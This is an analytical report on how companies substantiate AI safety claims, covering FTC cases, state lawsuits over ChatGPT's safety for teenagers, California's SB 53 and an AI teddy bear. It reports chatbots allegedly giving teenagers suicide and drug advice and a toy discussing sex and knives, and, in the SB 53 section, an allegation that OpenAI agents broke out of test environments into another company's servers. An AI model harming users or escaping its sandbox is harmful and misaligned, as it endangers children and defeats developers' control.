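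A provider's test results sometimes still apply after a company changes the product. If the company adds a filter that can only block whole replies, the provider's upper limit on harmful replies still holds, because the filter cannot make the model write a harmful one. The same reasoning does not apply to a limit on missed warnings, because the filter might block a reply that contained a warning. It also does not apply to new instructions or a retrieval system, which can change what the model writes.

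*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), a set of FTC replies to public comments, shows that the agency leaves arrangements for sharing test evidence to companies and their AI providers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the FTC to make DoNotPay obtain independent evaluations from the developer of its AI system. The FTC declined and pointed again to the general requirement that companies have evidence for their claims. A company whose model provider refuses to share test details can still advertise, but it has to do more of the testing itself or claim less.

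### Enforcement from 2024 to 2026

The FTC announced the DoNotPay case on 25 September 2024 as one of five in "Operation AI Comply" (EPIC, *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems*, 2024). Democrats then controlled the agency, but Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who now chairs it, voted for the case. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he described it as holding AI companies to "the same standards for honest-business conduct that apply to every industry" and distinguished this from regulating AI itself. Under his chairmanship, the FTC approved the final Workado order 3–0 and set aside the order against Rytr, another of the five companies, whose case concerned how customers might misuse its product.

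In January 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Growth Cave, which had claimed that its AI software would "automate nearly 100%" of the work of running an online course. Users had to upload advertisements and set appointments by hand, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a proposed order with an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" to small businesses with promises of large earnings. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had claimed that their AI service chose advertisements by listening to conversations near people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists.

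These cases are good evidence that the FTC still acts against false claims about AI. They are weaker evidence of how much testing it expects, because most of the 2026 cases concerned promised earnings or nonexistent features. A policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 is more relevant to error rates. According to DiResta, the FTC accepts in the statement that a wrong output does not by itself break the law, but warns that a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are.

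Workado and DoNotPay both settled, so no court decided whether their claims were deceptive or how much evidence would have been enough. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law to issue a complaint, and a settlement sets no binding precedent. Lawyers still study the orders, partly because the FTC reuses their wording. If Workado makes another unsupported accuracy claim, it risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, the figure the FTC gave in 2025. The FTC would have to bring a new case against a competitor that made the same claim, because the competitor isn't under the order.

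## ChatGPT promoted as safe for teenagers: testing a general claim of safety

OpenAI has used "safe" and similar words to promote ChatGPT to parents, and ten US states are now suing the company over ChatGPT's safety. The word "safe" doesn't include a number, as Workado's claim did, that anyone with enough sample texts could check.

### The lawsuits

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and accuses them of negligence and of deceptive and unfair practices under state consumer law. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued.

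There is less independent evidence than the number of suits suggests. The eight October complaints share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa's attorney general said the states filed separately so that each could use its own consumer law, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

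Everything in the complaints is still an allegation. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida asked a court in September to halt ChatGPT's development while its case runs. News coverage of the October suits mentions no ruling on that request or on whether any of OpenAI's statements was deceptive.

According to EPIC, Florida asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and an order barring OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

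### Which statements a test could settle

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental controls page, which carries the line "Built with safety in mind", as Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports. The state's first words are "Not so." Most of the marketing it objects to falls into three groups:

| Group | Example | What could settle it |
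|---|---|---|
| Aims | Safety is "core to our mission" | Very little, unless the company also made a specific promise |
| Assurances to parents | "Built with safety in mind"; a LinkedIn post whose link reads "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Tests of the product, once it is clear what parents take the words to mean |
| Silence about errors | Advertisements showing ChatGPT running a 2,000-acre farm, with no mention that it makes mistakes | Error rates on those tasks, and a survey of what viewers expect |

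The aims are the closest to puffery, since nobody can measure how central safety is to a mission. A numerical promise is easier to check. The complaint, citing a *New Yorker* article, alleges that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI and gave it 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute the allegation, although the team's work had little to do with teenagers.

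Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as adequately tested. This is a claim about process, and the company's records bear on it too. The complaint alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating the safety of GPT-4o, the model behind several of the deaths it describes, when the evaluation needed months. A court could fairly easily establish how long the testing took. Experts would have to judge whether a week was adequate, which would depend on what the testers did in that time.

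"Built with safety in mind" is the hardest claim to interpret. Read literally, it describes the developers' intentions, and it would be true even if they had thought about safety but failed to make the product safe. A parent reading it on a page about parental controls probably takes it to mean that a child can use ChatGPT without much risk. Florida's statute covers any representation or omission likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances", so the parent's reading matters more than the literal one.

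A survey could measure whether the safety line leads parents to believe that a teenager can safely use ChatGPT alone. Researchers would show the real page to 400 parents and a copy without the line to another 400, then ask both groups what they understand about ChatGPT from the page. Suppose 45 percent of the first group answer that a teenager can safely use it alone, compared with 20 percent of the second. The 25-point difference is the effect of the line, because the second group shows how many parents would believe this without it.

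The "safe by default" post is easier to test, because "by default" refers to settings. A tester could open accounts as a 15-year-old, change nothing and see which protections are on. Florida alleges that parents get alerts only if they and their child have linked accounts, and then only in "limited situations". If so, the alerts are not on by default, though the limits on what ChatGPT will say to a teenager may be.

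The third group covers the farm, healthcare posts, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". To show that errors are common, Florida cites a study in which about 45 percent of chatbot answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. That figure covers several companies' chatbots and one kind of question, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gets a farm's records wrong.

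Florida mainly pleads that these statements were false. It might find it easier to argue that OpenAI lacked evidence for them, as the FTC does in substantiation cases. Florida's statute requires courts to give "great weight" to federal interpretations of the FTC Act, so Florida appears able to make this argument.

### OpenAI's answer and its disclaimers

In response to the October suits, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI thus claims that its protections are better than its competitors', without claiming that they are perfect. To substantiate the comparison, it would have to run the same tests on its competitors' products.

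*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. The company said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

An average can hide the users the states are worried about. If 95 percent of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5 percent spent 100 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes. Likewise, a teenager who uses ChatGPT mostly for homework may also talk to it about suicide.

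ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. This partly answers the complaint about silence, but like other small print, it does little to correct a misleading advertisement. It also addresses the wrong risk. The notice gives a student reason to check a date in an essay, but a parent would not learn from it that the chatbot might encourage a distressed child's worst ideas.

OpenAI has published more specific warnings, but in places where few parents would look. It said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes", and admitted in a 2025 blog post that an update to GPT-4o had made it "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida quotes both to show that OpenAI knew of the dangers. A disclosure in a technical document can therefore hurt a company, because it proves that the company knew of a danger but doesn't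 warn customers. Putting the same warning on the page for parents is a better response than publishing less.

Altman has been blunter in interviews. Iowa's attorney general quoted him as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. That position is defensible, and anyone who writes a safety case has to decide how much harm is acceptable. But most parents would understand "safe" to mean something very different.

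### The teen version

In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversation. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states' allegations may all concern events before that release, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

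Improvements to the product in August do not make an earlier advertisement true. They matter more to what a court should order now, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the teen version and published its findings in October. Some of the protections did not work as intended, and the group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. A failure in ordinary use is enough to refute a claim that a protection works. It is weaker evidence of how many teenagers come to harm, which also depends on how often the protection fails and what happens when it does. The recommendation also involves a judgement about benefits, because a ban would affect teenagers who use the chatbot for schoolwork.

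### What the complaints offer as evidence of harm

The most disturbing evidence in Florida's complaint is about two teenagers who died. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations in which, according to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger and helped him write a note. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine two drugs. If the chat logs are quoted accurately, they disprove any claim that ChatGPT never responds dangerously to a young person, but they don't establish how often it does so or whether either teenager would have lived without ChatGPT.

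The complaint also cites research, much of which is about chatbots in general:

- The Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. This tests the right product, but researchers looking for failures do not write like a random sample of teenagers.
- A psychiatrist put a troubled teenager's bad ideas to several chatbots, including ChatGPT. They supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month 90 percent of the time. The figure pools the chatbots, so ChatGPT's own rate could be higher or lower.
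- In a survey by Florida Atlantic University, 13 percent of teenagers who used chatbots reported seeing suicidal messages and 15 percent reported encouragement towards risky behaviour or self-harm. These are teenagers' own accounts, and again cover many products.
- In a four-week MIT experiment, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so loneliness may have led to the use.

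Taken together, this is good evidence that ChatGPT could give teenagers dangerous replies when the researchers tested it in 2025. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT makes teenagers worse off on average, which the complaint also alleges. But an advertiser is supposed to have evidence for a safety claim, so uncertainty about the average effect does not help OpenAI much.

### What "safe for teenagers" would need

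To substantiate the phrase, a company would first have to name the harms it covers. OpenAI says its teen safeguards are designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. That list leaves out emotional dependence and drug advice, which is at issue in the Nelson case. It also doesn't address Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. A test can only support a claim about the harms it covers, but a parent who reads "safe" will assume the word covers all of these.

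The company then needs to specify what it is comparing the teen version with. The teen version could be safer than the adult version but less safe than a search engine, or than talking to nobody. Comparing the two versions is easy because the company can send the same test conversations to both, but parents deciding whether to allow a chatbot at all need a comparison with a search engine or with talking to nobody.

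**Age detection** affects every other result, because the teen protections do nothing for a teenager whom the software takes for an adult. Suppose the teen version gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 10,000 sensitive conversations and the adult version in 20. If the software recognises 90 percent of teenagers, the rate that teenagers really face is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.9 \text{ per } 10{,}000$$

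This is almost three times the rate in the teen version, and more than two-thirds of the dangerous replies go to teenagers the software failed to recognise. Recognising 99 percent of teenagers would lower the rate to about 1.2.

OpenAI and Florida disagree about how age checks work. In its complaint, Florida says the free version has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". OpenAI replied in June by describing a tool that predicts a user's age and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain. Both could be partly right, since predicting an age is not verifying it, and the tool probably has little information about people who use ChatGPT without an account. Treating doubtful cases as teenagers is a sensible rule, though some adults will get the restricted version by mistake. To evaluate the rule, the company would need a group of users whose real ages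 it knows, including teenagers who are trying to pass as adults.

Long conversations need their own tests. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 1 percent in a conversation of 10 replies and 26 percent in one of 300. Real replies are not independent, because each one depends on the conversation so far, so a conversation that has started to go wrong may keep going wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges. The Raine case involved extensive conversations, and a benchmark of single questions would miss failures that arise only over many replies.

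Finally, the company would have to look at **outcomes** for the teenagers themselves. Replies can follow every rule and still leave a lonely teenager more isolated, for example if the teenager gets a kind answer every night and stops calling friends. The best evidence would come from a randomised trial. OpenAI could have run one when it released the teen version, by giving it to randomly chosen families a few months before the rest and surveying both groups with their consent.

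The size of such a trial depends on the outcome. A trial needs about 1,600 teenagers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small change in a loneliness score, a tenth of a standard deviation. Serious self-harm is rarer. If 5 in 1,000 teenagers needed hospital treatment for it each year, a trial would need about 86,000 in each group, followed for a year, to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 6 in 1,000. Few researchers could recruit that many, but a company with millions of teenage users might. The company would need hospital records as well as chat logs, and an ethics board would want a rule for stopping early if one group did badly. A trial of early access would compare the teen version only with the ordinary one, so it could not show that either is better than no chatbot.

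### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI has published more about this than the complaints suggest. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. If it responded dangerously to only one in 1,000 of them, 1,200 people would get such a response every week.

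The same post gives test results for an updated GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated judge found that 91 percent of the new model's replies complied with OpenAI's rules, compared with 77 percent for the version before. Set against the list above, the figures look like this:

| What the claim needs | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
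| Named harms | Results for self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance | Drug advice, eating disorders, discouraging a teenager from seeking help |
| A comparison | The new model against older ones | Other products, or no chatbot |
| Age detection | Nothing in these results, which cover users of all ages | The share of teenagers recognised, and separate results for them |
| Long conversations | Over 95 percent "reliability" in a difficult set | How often long conversations fail in real use |
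| Outcomes | None | Whether users were better or worse off afterwards |

OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so the share of real conversations about suicide that go wrong is probably lower than the 9 percent implied by the 91 percent result. OpenAI also said that the update had cut non-compliant replies on this subject by about 65 percent in real use. That figure is more relevant to parents, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. A 65 percent cut could take the rate from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent, and only the lower rate would reassure parents much.

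The automated judge is another source of doubt. When OpenAI had clinicians grade replies, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Reasonable experts evidently differ about what makes a good reply to a suicidal person, and the grades of an automated judge trained on their views cannot be more certain than their own. A claim limited to replies that nearly all clinicians would call dangerous would be easier to support.

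These results are decent evidence that the October 2025 model handled difficult conversations about suicide better than its predecessor. They do not substantiate the claim that ChatGPT is "safe for teenagers", and they do not cover GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released by the time Florida sued.

### The FTC's investigation and its proposed statement

The FTC could ask OpenAI for the unpublished evidence. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer over the risks their technology may pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A year earlier it had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and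 the FTC may close this one without bringing a case.

The FTC also proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that could affect the states. It warns against misrepresenting how often a model's outputs are wrong, and it addresses when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to explain this. The order's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to give false results.

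One objection to the theory is that an altered output does not deceive people who know about the alteration. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it will not discuss methods of self-harm withholds true information but does not give the teenager a false belief. Nor does it deceive a parent who chose the teen version because it withholds such information. The theory is stronger where a law would make a model state something false and hide the reason.

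Another objection is that the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, does not expressly override state law, and that a policy statement does not bind courts the way a statute does. A state could also argue that "truthful" is a poor description of text that varies by chance between runs.

How much this matters to the ChatGPT suits depends on what the states win. An order to stop calling the product safe would change OpenAI's advertising but not its model. An order to block certain replies to teenagers would change the model's outputs, including some true ones, and OpenAI could then try to use the FTC's theory in its defence. Another passage of the executive order exempts state child-safety laws from the federal legislation it asks for.

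### SB 53 and statements about catastrophic risk

California has a law against false safety statements by AI developers, but it covers a different kind of harm. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misrepresent how well they follow their own published safety frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

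The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. It does not cover the claim that ChatGPT is "safe for teenagers", because harm to young users happens in separate conversations, which the law does not add together even if the total number of people harmed passes 50.

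Some of the October allegations come closer to a case under California's law. Arkansas cites OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments, including some that gained access to the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. If OpenAI had told the public that its agents could not escape, California might ask whether the statement was misleading, but it would also have to show that the risk met the law's threshold.

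SB 53 does not require a developer to have evidence before it makes a statement, and it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But a company would find it hard to show that a statement was reasonable without pointing to some testing. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, which outsiders can compare with the company's statements. The law does not require them to publish summaries of tests on conversations with teenagers.

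## An AI teddy bear built on an OpenAI model: who answers for the claim

Kumma is a stuffed bear with a microphone and speaker inside. It sends a child's words to a language model over the internet and speaks the reply. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells it for $99, and in November 2025 the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the customer chose another model. FoloToy was a wrapper company, and OpenAI was its model provider. When testers got the bear to talk about sex and knives, neither company had all the evidence needed to support a claim that it was safe for children.

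### What FoloToy promised and what the bear said

FoloToy calls Kumma "the perfect friend for both kids and adults" on its product page, and its online shop has also used the line "Built for Curious Kids. Designed for Thoughtful Parents." "Perfect" is puffery, but many parents would infer from these lines that the bear's conversation is suitable for a child.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Kumma and two other talking toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. On its default model, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. Early in a conversation, it tended to answer questions about mature topics briefly and then change the subject. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced role-play scenarios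 that the researchers had not mentioned.

The test shows that the safeguards could fail badly in a long conversation, and a company selling a talking toy should have tested for that. The researchers think a child would be unlikely to ask some of their questions, so the test doesn't show how often a child would hear such answers.

Murray and colleagues also note that FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails. Curio, which makes a talking toy rocket, was less careful and told parents in its app that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". When set for a five-year-old, the rocket readily discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. The rocket behaved much better than the bear, but Curio's claim was easier to disprove.

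### The suspension and the return to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules a day after PIRG published the report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a company-wide safety audit. By the end of the month, Kumma was back on sale. FoloToy said it had strengthened its content filters and added new safety rules to its cloud system.

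Landymore points out in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the review and testing took a week. A week can be long enough if software simulates the child, because a company can run thousands of long conversations in parallel. To give parents evidence from this review, FoloToy would have to publish how many conversations it ran, which model it tested, and how many conversations went wrong.

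It was unclear which model the bear used. Landymore found GPT-5.1 among the options in FoloToy's customer portal, while Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found that the company's website still advertised GPT-4o. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to the same website, the bear ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reported that OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that the suspension was still in force, though FoloToy was claiming to offer GPT-5.1. A later FoloToy page describes the toy as "Powered By GPT". That claim is objective, and FoloToy could presumably substantiate it with an invoice.

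PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. According to *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026), the group's 2026 report also found that the earlier problems had been fixed, but that it was less clear than before which model the bear was using. These results are good evidence that FoloToy improved the product, but weaker evidence of how the bear will behave after the next change of model, and parents may not know when that happens.

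Two other toys, of seven that PIRG tested in 2026, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Amazon then removed a number of AI toys and now requires brands to get approval before selling them. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight of the affected brands, and FoloToy is not among them. A California law will soon ban sales of such toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

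### Who could have held the evidence

No single company could have collected everything needed to support a claim that Kumma was suitable for children:

| Evidence | Who could hold it | The difficulty with Kumma |
|---|---|---|
| How the model handles sexual or dangerous questions | OpenAI | OpenAI did not allow under-13s to use its own chatbot, so it had little reason to test how small children talk |
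| Whether the bear's instructions and filters work | FoloToy | This requires tests of the finished toy, including long conversations |
| Who is talking | FoloToy and the parents | The bear had no age setting |
| Which model is answering | FoloToy and the customer | Customers could switch models, so each option needed its own tests |
| What happens in real homes | Mostly FoloToy | US law requires parental consent before a company collects young children's recordings |

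In PIRG's test, Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from the French company Mistral. Tests of GPT-4o would not have shown whether the toy was safe for a child when it ran that model.

OpenAI told PIRG that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Monitoring can miss violations that depend on the user's age, because a detailed conversation about sex may be acceptable in a product for adults, and the text alone may not show that the user is a four-year-old talking to a teddy bear. To find out, OpenAI would have to ask the developer who the product is for. When PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five providers, only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes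 each.

FoloToy was in the best position to find the fault before launch. If the bear became explicit in one in ten long conversations about mature topics, 30 such test conversations would have had a 96 percent chance of revealing the fault. OpenAI's public advice also said that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13, which would make it hard for FoloToy to argue that using an OpenAI model was, by itself, a reasonable basis for selling the bear to families.

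### When the model changes

A developer selects a model by putting its name in the software. Some names are aliases, such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can redirect to a newer version. The toy's replies may then change even though the toy company has changed nothing.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2 to 8 percent. A company's March test of GPT-3.5 would have been outdated by June.

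Suppose a toy company runs 3,000 simulated conversations without a failure, which supports the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The provider then updates the model, and the true rate becomes one in 50. If 10,000 children each have one conversation a day, about 200 conversations a day now fail, while the company's test report still shows no failures.

Version pinning means requesting a specific dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of the alias. It prevents this kind of silent update, but providers eventually retire old versions, and they can change the filters or servers around a model without changing its name. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's replies worse over the previous weeks. Pinning also leaves a model's existing faults in place, so if FoloToy had pinned GPT-4o and changed nothing else, Kumma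 would have kept failing in the same way.

Notice gives the toy company time to test a replacement. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' warning before it retires a publicly released model. The company could use that time as follows:

1. Keep every toy on the old version.
2. Run the full test set on the new version with the toy's own instructions and filters.
3. Move a small share of toys to the new version and watch for failures.
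4. Move the rest, and keep the old version available for as long as the provider allows.

A small routine check helps between updates, but it can't replace step 2. Running 150 conversations gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if failures occur in one conversation in 50, but only a 39 percent chance if they occur in one in 300.

Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's online safety, argues that manufacturers should re-evaluate a toy whenever they change AI provider, add conversational features or alter its filters. She compares this with testing a new fabric for a stuffed animal. The comparison understates the work, since a model, unlike a fabric, may change without the manufacturer knowing.

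### What the provider's contract promises

The standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published for developers in 2025 leave most of the risk with the developer. Large customers can negotiate different terms, but a small toy company probably can't.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise it comes "as is" | No promise that outputs are accurate or free of errors |
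| Checking outputs | The developer's job | The developer's job |
| Provider's indemnity | Covers intellectual property claims | Covers intellectual property claims |
| Developer's indemnity | Covers claims about its application or its breach of the terms | Covers claims about its inputs or its breach of the usage rules |
| Limit on most liability | Roughly the last 12 months' fees | Roughly the last 12 months' fees |

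An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. If a publisher sued a toy company because the bear recited a copyrighted story, OpenAI might have to pay. If a family sued OpenAI because the bear gave their child dangerous advice, the toy company might have to pay, but OpenAI could recover only what the company's assets and insurance would cover.

None of the warranties in the table is a safety claim about children. OpenAI's documentation could describe GPT-4o accurately even if GPT-4o were a poor choice for a teddy bear. The terms also don't give the toy company test results broken down by age or topic.

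A provider's usage rules tell developers what they may build. OpenAI's rules require developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that claimed to use Gemini. A rule like Google's may help a provider defend itself in court, but it is weak evidence of what the model will say to a child in a product that breaks the rule.

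### Why a warranty is not evidence of safety

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller creates an express warranty by making a factual statement or promise that becomes part of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. "The perfect friend" is probably an opinion, but "This bear will not discuss sexual topics" would be a warranty, and small print elsewhere generally could not cancel it.

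A warranty has an advantage for customers over the rule on substantiation, because a family whose bear was not as promised would not have to show that the company was careless or lacked evidence. The usual compensation is the difference in value between the bear as promised and the bear as delivered, which can't be much more than $99, plus losses the breach caused, such as medical bills.

A generous warranty is weak evidence that an AI teddy bear is safe, because parents may not find out when it misbehaves in a child's bedroom. It is better evidence for a product like a washing machine, whose owner notices when it stops, so a company that sold bad ones would have to pay out more often. Suppose one bear in ten has an explicit conversation with a child, but only one in ten of those parents finds out and asks for a $99 refund. The company then pays 99 cents per bear sold, the same as if one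 bear in 100 failed and every parent claimed. It could cover those refunds by adding 99 cents to the price, without testing the bear.

Insurance has the same weakness, because an insurer needs to estimate what it will pay out, and harms that never lead to a claim cost it nothing. If one family in 10,000 wins $50,000, the expected cost is $5 per bear, and a company can buy cover for somewhat more than that while its product keeps failing. A general liability policy may also not cover the bear. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy forms for many US insurers, has offered standard wording that lets them exclude harm from generative AI from these policies.

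An insurer can still produce useful evidence if it tests the product before setting a price. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system's performance drops below its initial level. Such a policy requires measuring the initial performance and having some way to detect a drop. Those measurements could help substantiate a safety claim if they cover the failures the claim is about.

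### When a supplier answers for the claim in the United States

FoloToy is responsible in the US for its own advertising even though it is based in Singapore, because the FTC Act covers foreign conduct that causes foreseeable injury in the US. Collecting a penalty abroad may be hard, though. In a March 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the FTC to act against AI toy companies and called the companies' claims about tutoring, companionship and emotional support "largely unsubstantiated". An earlier letter, dated 11 February (U.S. Senate, 2026), pressed FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, for more information about questions from the previous December. Neither letter is a finding that FoloToy broke the law.

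Suppliers can also be liable for claims that reach customers through someone else. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear to shops under labels such as "Natural Merino", although some of it was only a tenth wool. The shops knew this, but their customers did not. The Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible because it had given the shops the means to deceive. Similarly, under an FTC rule, advertising agencies may be liable if they helped prepare an advertisement and knew or should have known that it was deceptive.

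A model provider could meet either test. It would resemble the underwear manufacturer if it gave toy companies the slogan "tested safe for three-year-olds" without doing the tests, and the agency if it helped write a joint advertisement with a toy company. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did neither for Kumma, and its own advice went against such a safety claim.

In 2024 the FTC applied a broader theory of liability to Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool with a feature for generating customer reviews. The commission voted three to two to charge the company with giving others the means to deceive. It alleged that the tool invented details unrelated to what the user had typed and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. It did not allege that Rytr had published a fake review itself. The commission's order banned Rytr from selling any service for generating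 reviews.

In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It reasoned that a tool is not unlawful just because some customers might misuse it.

The reversal makes the current FTC less likely to pursue OpenAI just for supplying the model in Kumma. It doesn't protect a provider that makes a false claim itself or writes one for its customers. Because Rytr settled, no court ruled on the theory, and a later commission could revive it.

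A family can instead try product liability law, which doesn't depend on advertising. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The judge also let her proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so her claims survived an early challenge but were not tested at trial.

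### EU duties along the supply chain

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required any company that releases a new general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their products. Providers of older models, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep the documentation up to date, and it must be good enough for companies building on the model to understand what the model can and cannot do.

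The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's intended tasks, its usage rules, the technical requirements for integration and information about its training and testing data, but not test results. A toy company could argue that it needs failure rates for conversations with children to understand a model's limits, but the Act does not expressly entitle it to those rates.

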